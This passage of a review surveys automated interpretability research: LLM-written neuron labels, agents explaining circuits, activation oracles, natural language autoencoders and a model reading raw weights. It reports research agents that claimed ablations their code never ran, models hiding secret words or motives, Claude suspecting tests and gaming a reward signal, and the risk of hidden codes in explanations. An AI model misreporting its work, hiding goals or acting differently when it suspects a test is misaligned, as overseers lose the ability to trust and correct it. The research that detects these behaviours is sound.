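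They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron in a given context and which later ones use its output, and they grouped similar cases into what they call modes. One neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare second mode for tornadoes. Most neurons have a single mode, or one that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect. They concede that some neurons do have several unrelated meanings.

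A judge model, given only the agents' descriptions, then predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was 95% accurate when the alternatives were random text. That is a fairly easy test, because random text is usually about something else. For a neuron that fires on passages about Colorado, the label "American geography" would do nearly as well on this test as "Colorado", although it is much less precise.

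The second test resembles the ablation score of 2023. The researchers silenced a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then filled in activations simulated from the neuron's description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that the method could possibly repair. If silencing a neuron did 100 units of damage and a perfect result could repair 80, the description would have repaired about 58. The 73% is still impressive, because a description that only sounded right would repair nothing.

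In the third test, the judge wrote new text meant to activate the neuron. Some of this text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The result doesn't depend on a model's opinion of the label, because the test measures the subject's response to the text. Such text would be hard to write without understanding something about what drives the neuron. But the test can't rule out other triggers that the description leaves out.

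### From 1.7% to 90%

Four weeks earlier, Goodfire had published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long informal essay that drew much more attention. Its author, Nick Cammarata, had the original idea at OpenAI of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons. He writes that the 2023 project found about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of another open model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of its neurons have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

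The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show a fiftyfold improvement in interpretation. The 1.7% is the share of neurons whose labels predicted their activations well. The 90% is the share of what Cammarata calls neuron poles that have one main job, with a neuron's positive and negative activations treated separately. A pole can have one main job even if no short label predicts its weaker activations. Cammarata says in a note that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what one regards as "one thing". His example is a neuron for Donald Trump that also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people around Trump, which a strict judge would call separate topics.

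Whether a neuron seems to represent a single concept can depend on whether it is judged by what activates it or by how it affects the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". The automatic label, from Choi and colleagues' method, doesn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap, who did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The model they studied dates from 2024, so a good part of the apparent change since 2023 must come from asking what neurons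 do instead of what activates them.

The models being labelled changed as well. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an early image model, with a more modern architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new version. This is the best evidence that newer networks are easier to label, although it concerns an image model and relies on Cammarata's judgement of what counts as easy. Bills and colleagues had earlier found a hint of the same effect when a different activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output, raised their labels' scores. They also found that larger models scored lower, so size alone can't explain the better results for newer models.

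The clearest evidence that explainers have improved comes from experiments that kept the subject model fixed. More attempts per neuron, better prompts and rounds of revision each raised scores on the same neurons. Scores also rose, though by less, under a scoring method close to the one used in 2023. GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 averaged about 0.15 in 2023, and the Transluce labels averaged 0.38 in 2024 with the same kind of prompted simulator. This comparison still mixes a better explainer with a newer subject model and different text.

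These results don't show exactly how much of the jump from 1.7% to 90% came from better explainers, and how much from differences in the models being labeled and the grading standards. To separate these, someone would have to run the 2026 agents on GPT-2 and the 2023 procedure on a current model, then grade all the labels by both standards. Until then, the jump is poor evidence for how quickly explainers are improving.

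### The dispute over the Goodfire work

Some researchers greeted Cammarata's essay as a historic result, and others thought it changed little. Goodfire has a commercial stake in how people receive the essay. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during those talks.

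According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Potts had doubted neuron labels before, as a co-author of *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), which found high error rates even in the labels that GPT-4 was most confident about and questioned whether neurons are the right thing to explain. Cammarata himself called the essay a working hypothesis and promised technical results, which the paper by Tigges and colleagues supplied. The paper's ablation test answers part of the older criticism because it checks whether a description captures a neuron's effect on the model.

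Goodfire's sparsity result comes from one model. inneratom-ai (2026) later tried to reproduce it on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Goodfire had left out its model's shared expert, which processes every token. Including it raises the share of active neurons the model keeps under Goodfire's rule from the reported 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all neurons together lowers that share to 12%. Both shares are still small, so the finding holds in a weaker form, although the number of neurons needed per token grows with model size.

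A second criticism from inneratom-ai concerns labels more directly. A neuron inside an expert only processes the tokens that the router sends there. If the router has already sorted the tokens by topic, the neuron will look specialised even if it does little of the sorting itself. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on the model Goodfire used, where routing depends much less on what the token is. It also plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure, and that study would be more informative for the bootstrapping argument than another measurement of sparsity.

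Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), he also thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far. His reaction fits his earlier position. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues explained that their team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks to problems where they could measure whether interpretability helped.

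There is some early evidence that labels are useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used automatic labels to help choose neurons for detecting harmful text, in some cases leaving the choice to a Claude agent. The neurons generally did better than a keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer who only wants a filter would still train a classifier, but neurons are more attractive when nobody has collected examples of the problem yet.

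Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His number is compatible with Cammarata's because Hilton's is about the workings of a whole model, while Cammarata's is about whether single neurons have one main job. Someone can know that a neuron responds to Colorado without knowing how the model calculates a Colorado tax bill. Cammarata has accepted much of this criticism. He told MIT Technology Review that some readers had taken his claims too far, that he had not announced a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

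The choice of text is another difficulty. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises both Goodfire publications but recalls that researchers originally wanted to look inside models to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unforeseen situations. A label based on ordinary text may be accurate for that text but wrong in those situations. Bills and colleagues gave the same warning about their own labels in 2023. Goodfire's agents can go beyond the corpus by writing new text, but they will mostly write what their current guess about the neuron suggests.

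## Can AI agents explain circuits without human help?

A label describes one neuron or feature, but to explain a circuit, an agent has to work out what each of several parts does and how they use one another's output. In tests from 2026, agents often managed this for small circuits that people had already located. They were worse at designing and running the experiments that would confirm their ideas. Researchers also found that comparing agents' explanations with published human ones is a bad way to measure the agents' skill.

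### Finding a circuit and explaining it

Most circuits consist of attention heads and MLP layers. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, using a weight for how much each token contributes. An MLP layer is a block of neurons that processes each token separately.

An ordinary algorithm can already do much of the work of finding a circuit, without a language model to run the search. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) introduced one called ACDC. The researcher first picks a behaviour, such as GPT-2 Small continuing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. The researcher then collects prompts that trigger the behaviour and similar prompts that don't.

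ACDC treats the model as a graph in which each edge carries activations from one part to another. Working backwards from the output, it takes one edge at a time and overwrites its activation with one from a prompt that doesn't trigger the behaviour. It removes the edge for good if

D(model, circuit without the edge) − D(model, circuit with the edge) < τ

D measures how far the circuit's next-token probabilities are from the full model's, and τ is a threshold the researcher chooses. On the year task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

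The algorithm still depends on human choices. On two small test networks, it did badly when Conmy and colleagues took the replacement activations from other prompts, but it recovered the circuits perfectly when they used zeros.

A list of 68 edges doesn't explain how the model compares years. Human researchers worked out that some early parts respond to the "17" and that later parts raise the scores of larger numbers. Conmy and colleagues left this step to people, and interpretability agents now attempt it.

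### The experimental loop

Interpretability agents follow the same cycle of observing, guessing, testing and revising as human researchers. The method goes back to two MIT projects. The first, *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), built over 2,000 functions that mimic parts of networks and let language models experiment on them. The researchers knew each function's rule, so they could grade the models' answers.

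One function gave high values to words about road transport. A GPT-4 agent first tested words such as "cat", "tree" and "car", and only "car" scored high. It then tried other vehicles. "Bus" and "motorcycle" scored high, while "boat" and "helicopter" scored near zero. The agent correctly concluded that the function responds to ground vehicles.

Even so, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It tended to miss exceptions, such as a region excluded from a function that returns countries' capitals. It could also misread its own results. One numerical function fell sharply around 6. The agent tested every whole number from −50 to 50 and got values that showed this drop, but reported that the drop was between −6 and 0.

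Part of the trouble was the agents' choice of inputs. Common words like "apple" and "dog" reveal little about a function that responds only to spiders. When the researchers gave GPT-4 ten starting examples, two of them relevant, its success on functions that detect a concept rose from 56% to 89%. But it did equally well with those examples and no experiments. Experiments were more useful for functions that map one thing to another, such as a country to its capital, raising success from 74% to 92%.

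*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, an agent that studies real image models. MAIA could look up the images that activate a neuron most, generate new images and edit existing ones. For instance, it could replace a dog's bow tie to see whether the neuron's activation fell. For artificial neurons whose behavior was already known, human judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of human experts 53% of the time.

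MAIA still needed supervision because it was prone to confirmation bias and drew conclusions from too few images. As a partial remedy, it could send results to a fresh copy of the underlying model, which described them without access to the earlier experiments.

### Networks with known mechanisms

FIND and MAIA mostly tested descriptions of single functions or neurons. To grade an explanation of a circuit, researchers need a network whose mechanism they already know. A program called Tracr builds such networks by translating short pieces of code directly into weights. These weights don't resemble those of a trained network, so a later project, InterpBench, trains a network to follow the same circuit and penalises it for relying on parts outside it. The resulting network has fairly realistic weights and a known mechanism.

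Khan, Kohli and colleagues used 84 of these networks for their benchmark in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (June 2026). The circuits have 163 parts altogether, and each circuit has two on average and ten at most. The researchers traced each part to the code it carries out, then labelled the part with a short description and one of five role tags. For example, an "indicator" detects a property of one token, and an "aggregator" summarises several tokens.

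One of the networks calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". Its MLP layer marks each token as "x" or not. An attention head in the next layer then averages these marks over all the tokens so far, giving each the same weight:

| Token | c | x | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer: is this token "x"? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention head: average so far | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the list of parts and some inputs and outputs, but neither the code nor a description of the task. It started with the MLP layer and found that the layer's output for "x" was about 2.65 away from its outputs for other letters, which were at most 0.07 apart. It hypothesised that the layer detects "x". To test this, it replaced the output for "x" with the output for "c", and then did the reverse. The network behaved almost exactly as if the letters themselves had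 changed, with effects of 0.97 and 0.99 out of 1. The agent correctly tagged the layer as an indicator.

The attention head was harder to explain. In one run, the agent got half marks for a description saying that the head attends mainly to the "x" tokens and works out the fraction from them. This can't be right, because if "x" counted twice as much as other letters, the network would answer 1/2 for the third token above instead of 1/3. The agent planned to test its account by replacing the head's output with its average value and checking whether the answers got worse. They would get worse whether or not its account was correct, because the network depends on the head either way.

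### How well the agents scored

Khan and colleagues ran the same agent program with four different language models. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also graded all the descriptions, and each description received the lower of its two grades. The grades agreed well with those of human raters on a sample.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
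| Correct role tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of part descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look. Most MLP layers in the benchmark are "mappers", which transform each token separately, and most attention heads are "aggregators". Someone could get 64% right without running any experiments by giving every part the most common tag for its type.

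The task scores are also weak evidence of understanding, because an agent can often guess the task from the inputs and outputs. Its instructions were to trust these examples if they conflicted with the mechanism it had found. On 31 of the circuits, the researchers tried Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without the prescribed loop. It described the task correctly just as often, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases and never loaded the network in four.

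The quality of the part descriptions is therefore the most informative score. The best agent scored 0.59, slightly better than if every description had been half right. Such descriptions give a researcher a useful first draft, but nobody could rely on them without checking them. Running the whole benchmark with the three commercial models cost between $34 and $148, or at most $1.76 per circuit.

### Where the runs failed

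The first hypotheses were seldom the problem. On a sample of 17 parts, a human rater found that nearly all the hypotheses from the three commercial models followed from what the agent had observed. Qwen more often added unsupported details.

The agents had more trouble testing their hypotheses. Raters scored each test plan from 0 to 2 on whether the experiment could support or refute the claim. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71, Gemini 1.41 and Claude 1.24. The raters agreed only moderately on these scores, so the ranking is rough. A typical weak plan, like the one for the attention head above, showed that a part mattered without testing the agent's claim about it.

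Good plans also failed when the code didn't run. The mistakes were simple, such as arrays of the wrong shape, or token positions that were off by one because the agent didn't count the marker at the start of the text. An agent had five attempts at the code in each stage and three hypotheses per part, after which it kept its last guess as a tentative answer and moved on. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests but left more parts unresolved than Claude or Gemini, because so much of its code failed.

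The researchers also removed the testing stage and took the first hypothesis as the answer. Description quality fell by no more than 0.07 for any model, so apparently most of the correct descriptions were correct before testing. Khan and colleagues rightly insist that a correct guess still needs a causal test before anyone accepts it as an explanation, since outside a benchmark there are no known answers to check it against.

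Stronger models and better software will probably remove many of the coding errors. Poorly designed tests are more worrying for the trust claim, because an experiment that runs smoothly but tests the wrong thing looks like confirmation, whereas a crash is an obvious failure.

### A circuit in a real language model

The benchmark networks are small and do well-defined algorithmic tasks. To test a more realistic case, the researchers gave the agents ten parts of Llama-3-8B involved in adding three numbers. Earlier research had located the circuit, and Khan and colleagues worked out each part's role with their own experiments.

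They deliberately included four parts that look important but aren't. The logit lens, which converts a part's output directly into token scores, often produces scores for these parts that favour the right answer. Yet removing any one of the four leaves the model's accuracy at 99% or 100%.

Claude got eight of the ten parts right and two partly right. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, but here it got one right and seven wrong, often because it treated logit lens signals as proof that a part mattered. Ten parts is a small sample, but the reversal suggests that a good score on artificial circuits doesn't guarantee good work on natural ones.

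The loop worked well on one attention head that would have seemed to do nothing in a single patching experiment. Claude first hypothesised that it was one of the main heads carrying the third number. Removing the head didn't lower accuracy, so Claude rejected that hypothesis and proposed that the head was a backup. It then removed the head together with two stronger ones that carry the same number, and accuracy fell well below what it was with only those two removed.

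### Published circuits as an answer key

Researchers can also test agents on circuits that people have already explained. In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 on six circuits from earlier papers, the largest containing 64 attention heads. The agent proposed several hypotheses at a time and chose its own experiments, using about 14 tool calls on each part of a circuit. Claude then grouped the parts that seemed to do the same job, and a second model, GPT-5, tried to match each of the agent's descriptions to the right human one.

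The agent's results came close to the human accounts but didn't consistently match them. The agent did about as well as a one-shot version, in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanation in a single pass. Either designing experiments added little, or the grading couldn't detect what it added.

There is some evidence that the grading was at fault. One of the six circuits helps GPT-2 Small identify who receives something. If a text has Mary and John visiting a shop and ends with "John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". While studying one attention head in this circuit, the agent tried other verbs, swapped the order of the names and replaced the people with companies. It concluded that the head works only for human names. The one-shot version could not have discovered this, but the agent got no credit for it because the judge only checked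 whether a description matched the published one.

The Mary-and-John circuit is also famous. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about it without providing any experimental data, Claude listed the attention heads involved and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled findings about the circuit. Claude's recall was easy to overlook because it never mentioned recognising the task during its analysis, and its explanations mostly avoided the paper's vocabulary. For another circuit, which tracks objects in boxes, Claude didn't recall any published findings but still guessed a mechanism much like the published one.

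The researchers mixed scrambled data into the experimental results to test whether the agent was using them at all. Its accuracy fell substantially once scrambled data made up more than 70% of the mix, so memory alone can't explain its performance. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed. The agent may have found the pattern despite the noise or filled the gaps from memory.

The human answers were sometimes wrong or incomplete too. One paper had labeled a head in the small open model Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When the researchers checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label may still fit the narrow task in the original paper, but it describes the head poorly in general.

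In the circuit that tracks objects in boxes, the original paper described 40 heads as fetching the correct object. In the new measurements, only 12 attended most to that object in more than half of the examples, and one of the 40 did so in just 2%. An agent that described these heads accurately could lose marks for contradicting the original paper.

Khan and colleagues avoided both problems on their benchmark by using networks with known mechanisms and leaving out the Mary-and-John task. Memorisation is a greater risk in their Llama case, although the paper describing that circuit appeared after the stated training cut-offs of the models they used.

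### Swapping parts that do the same job

Haklay and colleagues proposed a test that needs no human answer key. If two attention heads really do the same job, exchanging them should barely change the model's output. They swap the weights in two steps, because one set of weights determines which tokens a head attends to and another determines what it copies from them. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is the average effect of the two swaps:

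distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ × (change from swapping where they attend + change from swapping what they copy)

Each change is a standard measure of how far the model's next-token probabilities move. The researchers then check whether the heads that an agent has grouped together are closer to one another than to the heads in other groups. For each head, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's score is

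s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A head with a = 0.20 and b = 0.25 scores 0.2. Scores near 1 mean the groups are tight and well separated, and negative scores mean a head is closer to another group than to its own.

On the five circuits they tested this way, random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18 on average, and the human experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the one-shot version's were in a similar range. So the agent's groups were better than chance but usually looser than the experts'. Results varied a lot between runs. On a circuit that completes acronyms, the best run scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the experts, so a researcher could run an agent many times and keep the tightest grouping.

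The test checks the groups but not their descriptions, so an agent that sorted every head correctly and then described each group wrongly would get a perfect score. Haklay and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept.

### Checking the agent's work

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) draws on several months of using agents in the company's own interpretability research. Goodfire found that agents for running experiments differ from agents for writing software. The most important tool was a notebook server, a program that lets an agent run code in steps and keep the results in memory. Khan and colleagues' agents could not keep results in memory between steps, which may have contributed to their failures.

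Experiments produce code, so a checker can compare an agent's written account of its work with what it did. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues built agents for this in *The Story Is Not the Science* (2026). According to Khan and colleagues, these agents check interpretability findings against the underlying code, data and evidence instead of judging only the written account.

Chenhao Tan, one of Bai's co-authors, described a system called MechEvalAgent in the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*. MechEvalAgent checks whether the researchers or agents followed their plan, whether their experiments give the same results when rerun, and whether the findings extend to new cases. It found agents that claimed to have run ablations (experiments that disable part of a model) when their code showed they had not.

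Tan calls interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents, because most experiments need only a model and some computing power, and researchers can test many claims by intervening on the model. But he argues that automating the research won't advance the field unless some of the evaluation is automated too, and that researchers don't yet have the tools to evaluate these agents. Code can check whether an ablation took place, but someone still has to judge whether it was the right experiment for the claim, which was a weak point of the agents in Khan and colleagues' tests.

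## Can a model read another model's activations or weights directly?

Interpretability agents work out what part of a network does by experimenting on it. A language model can also be given the subject model's raw activations or weights and asked what they mean, without a list of features or a located circuit. This is a more direct approach. Researchers have done it with activations since at least 2024, and a group at MIT did it with weights in November 2026. Activation readers already help developers study their newest models, although their descriptions often include made-up details. The results on weights are more surprising but come from much smaller networks.

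### Questions with known answers

An activation has the same form as the list of numbers a model makes from each token, so a researcher can insert an activation in place of a token's list and ask the model about it. Without special training this works badly, because the model has not been given activations in that position before. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls this mismatch the main weakness of methods that skip such training. In *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026), researchers inserted activations from scientific papers into Qwen3-4B-Instruct and asked for each paper's topic. The model replied that the document was empty. It did better when asked to continue a text beginning "The following is a scientific abstract", but 100 of its 500 answers degenerated into repetition.

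Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained the explainer, a copy of the subject model, to answer questions about the subject's activations. They needed activations whose meaning they already knew, so they put an instruction, such as an order to talk like a pirate, in front of a conversation and had a GPT model write questions and answers about the instruction. They ran the subject on the whole text, inserted some of its activations into the explainer, and trained the explainer to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The method resembles the way developers teach language models to answer questions about images.

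This training covers only the kinds of things researchers can plant, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists doubtful generalisation among LatentQA's limits. *Doc2LoRA* also reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from its released code and trained model. But the idea doesn't depend on that release, because another team trained new explainers on the same questions and got useful results.

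### Activation Oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) wanted to train an explainer, or oracle, that could answer any question about an activation, including questions unlike those in its training. They trained it on the LatentQA questions, seven sets of yes/no questions (such as whether a statement is true), and a task in which it predicts up to 20 tokens just before or after the ones whose activations it received. Any text can supply examples for the prediction task. They used about a million examples, and training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took only 10 hours on one high-end GPU.

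The oracle's prompt contains the layer number, a placeholder for each activation and a question in ordinary words. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the subject's activation at the placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at that position, v is the subject's activation, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the formula divides v by 20 before adding it. Activations from different layers can differ greatly in size, so the formula matches v's length to h's.

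The main tests used subjects that researchers had fine-tuned to hide something. The oracles had been trained only on the ordinary versions of these models. In one test, the subject gives hints about a secret word but never states it. The oracle named the word only 21% of the time, but the best earlier interpretability method named it 4% of the time. In another, the subject follows encoded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle scored 59%, against 52% for the best earlier method. On three of four tasks, the oracles matched or beat every earlier method, including methods that only question the subject. They are also simpler to use, since the earlier methods needed tuning for each task.

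An oracle could also get the right answer without learning anything about how the subject works. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raised the possibility that the oracle reconstructs the text the subject was reading and answers from that. If the subject was reading an angry letter, the oracle could recover the letter's words from the activations and report that the writer is angry, as anyone who read the letter could.

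To test whether explainers can extract information that isn't in the text, researchers fine-tune a subject on facts about invented people. They then give the explainer the activations from a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and ask about something the subject has learned but the sentence doesn't mention, such as her favourite food. The accuracy of earlier LatentQA explainers was within statistical error of chance. Karvonen and colleagues' explainers reached about 14% on open models, where an untrained explainer scored 5%, and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. So their explainers do extract some of this information, but much less than the subjects can state, since the open models answered over 80% of such questions when asked directly. Part of the gap may be due to the subjects' brittle knowledge, as their accuracy fell to near chance when the researchers rephrased the questions as yes/no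 questions.

The oracles' worst flaw is that they guess. Their training doesn't teach them to express doubt, so they usually give an answer even when they have little evidence. Researchers at Anthropic who trained their own oracles found that rewording a question could move scores by 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a model's response to a request for ways to bypass electronic locks, it said that users choose "C4YOURSELF" because the name is memorable, which had nothing to do with the request. Answers like this are hard to catch because an oracle can infer from the question what a plausible answer would sound like.

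*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also reports that the oracles' answers are vague and that there is no way to verify that they are faithful. Its proposed remedies include better training conversations, activations from several layers at once, and text that the subject model wrote itself. The researchers expect these changes to solve the problems only partly.

### From activation to text and back

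In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that needs neither questions nor known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, make two further copies of the subject. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text. The other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Each round of training goes as follows:

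1. The subject reads some text, and the researchers save one activation h from a middle or late layer.
2. The verbalizer receives h in place of a token and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor receives only the explanation and outputs its estimate ĥ of the activation.
4. The researchers adjust the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h. They train the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer ĥ comes to h.

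They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 10 and the reconstructions give an error of 3, the FVE is 0.7. Anthropic's autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

A high FVE guarantees that the explanation carries a good deal of information about the activation, because the explanation is the reconstructor's only input, but it doesn't guarantee that a person can read that information. In early experiments, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their FVE went up. The researchers now start by training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gets the FVE to 0.3 or 0.4 before the loop begins. They also penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from where it started.

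The verbalizer's readable text could still contain a hidden code, for instance in its word choice or the order of its points. To check, the researchers paraphrased explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning. The researchers think a code would probably emerge with enough training.

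### When the explanation is false

Accurate reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that every claim in an explanation is true. When the subject read a text about Korean history, the explanation mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real historical source that the text never named. A mistake like this can still help the reconstructor because it points to the right country and period. Deleting true claims from an explanation damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average, so reconstruction quality is a poor test of any single claim. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as the FVE rose, so more training of the same kind is unlikely to fix the problem.

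Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the explanations for themes. Claims were more often right when they concerned the general topic of a text rather than its details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. The researchers found both patterns by comparing the explanations with the text the subject model had read. The claims safety researchers most want are about what the model was thinking, and nobody can check those against the text.

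Another reason to be cautious about such claims is that the verbalizer began by learning another model's guesses about a model's thoughts. Opus 4.5 wrote these guesses as summaries, following a prompt to describe what a language model reading the text must be "thinking about". The researchers concede that this introduces unknown biases. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

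The best support comes from experiments that test an explanation against the model's behaviour. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the end of that line suggested that it planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to Claude's activation. Claude then changed its rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". In another experiment, Claude gave even numbers when asked for odd ones, because its instructions indicated a reward for even numbers. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made it give odd numbers more often. That result is fragile because Claude's original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and didn't appear to replicate on the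 public version of the model.

The explanations also led to a discovery that researchers confirmed in the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the explanations showed it treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples when they looked.

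Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the explanations suggested Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. The difference is in the expected direction, and making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the measured rate of suspicion. But these rates aren't reliable as absolute measures. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, the explanations showed suspicion less often than Claude stated it openly, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. In an auditing game, investigators found a model's hidden motive 12–15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it.

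The method takes a lot of compute. Training an autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, and reading every token becomes impractical once a transcript is longer than about 10,000 tokens. The method also describes only what an activation contains at one point, not how the model computed it. In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Hao proposes a variant that would describe what happens between an earlier layer and a later one.

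Activation Oracles and Anthropic's autoencoders both use a copy of the model being studied as the explainer, but other researchers have trained one model to read a different model's activations.

### GPT-6 Astra on raw weights

A network's weights determine what it does on every text, but its activations differ from text to text, so a model that reads activations can miss behaviour that the chosen texts don't bring out. Researchers had already tried to train networks to read weights, but *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) notes that much of that work only recovered how a network was trained or how well it performed.

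In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general model with no training for the task. They gave it the 17,253 weights of a small network that plays a game on a grid and asked it to name the game without code or a calculator. Astra got all four games right: Breakout (with 99% confidence), Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. Separately, Astra edited 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and raised the smaller model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark from 7.9% to 48.1%.

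The researchers released every prompt, reply and piece of code from their eight experiments, along with the networks. An audit of all 1,125 of Astra's turns confirmed that it had only the tools each experiment allowed. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, used this material to sort the results by the strength of their evidence:

| What Astra did | Result | Weight of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
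| Edited Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1% | Strong, and an outside engineer rebuilt and re-tested the edit; one run per budget |
| Repaired a network that drives a simulated car | From 0 of 256 successes to 1,024 of 1,024 | Strong, but one task and one edit |
| Wrote networks for games from scratch | Scored 517 against 25 for a trained network in Breakout, but 53 against 89 in Seaquest | Strong for writing weights; no evidence of understanding trained ones |
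| Found the attention heads that copy text in three small language models | Exact match with measurements | Good, using a published human method |
| Named the language those models had learned | 6 of 6 attempts | Weak: confidence of only 0.48 to 0.62 among three options |
| Named the game or shape a tiny network had learned | 4 of 4 games, 3 of 3 shapes | Weak: few cases, with revealing layouts |
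| Picked out a sycophantic model | 0 of 4 from weights alone; 3 of 3 after seeing attention patterns | Weak: three lucky guesses have a 1 in 8 chance |

The strongest results mostly involve changing or writing networks rather than reading them. To write a Breakout network, Astra designed a simple program that works out where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, then expressed the program as weights. An interpreter has the reverse task of recovering such a program from a trained network. The search for copying heads is the best evidence of reading, because the researchers could measure the right answer. The sycophancy test is closest to what a safety researcher would want to know, and in that test the weights alone weren't enough.

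### How the Qwen edit worked

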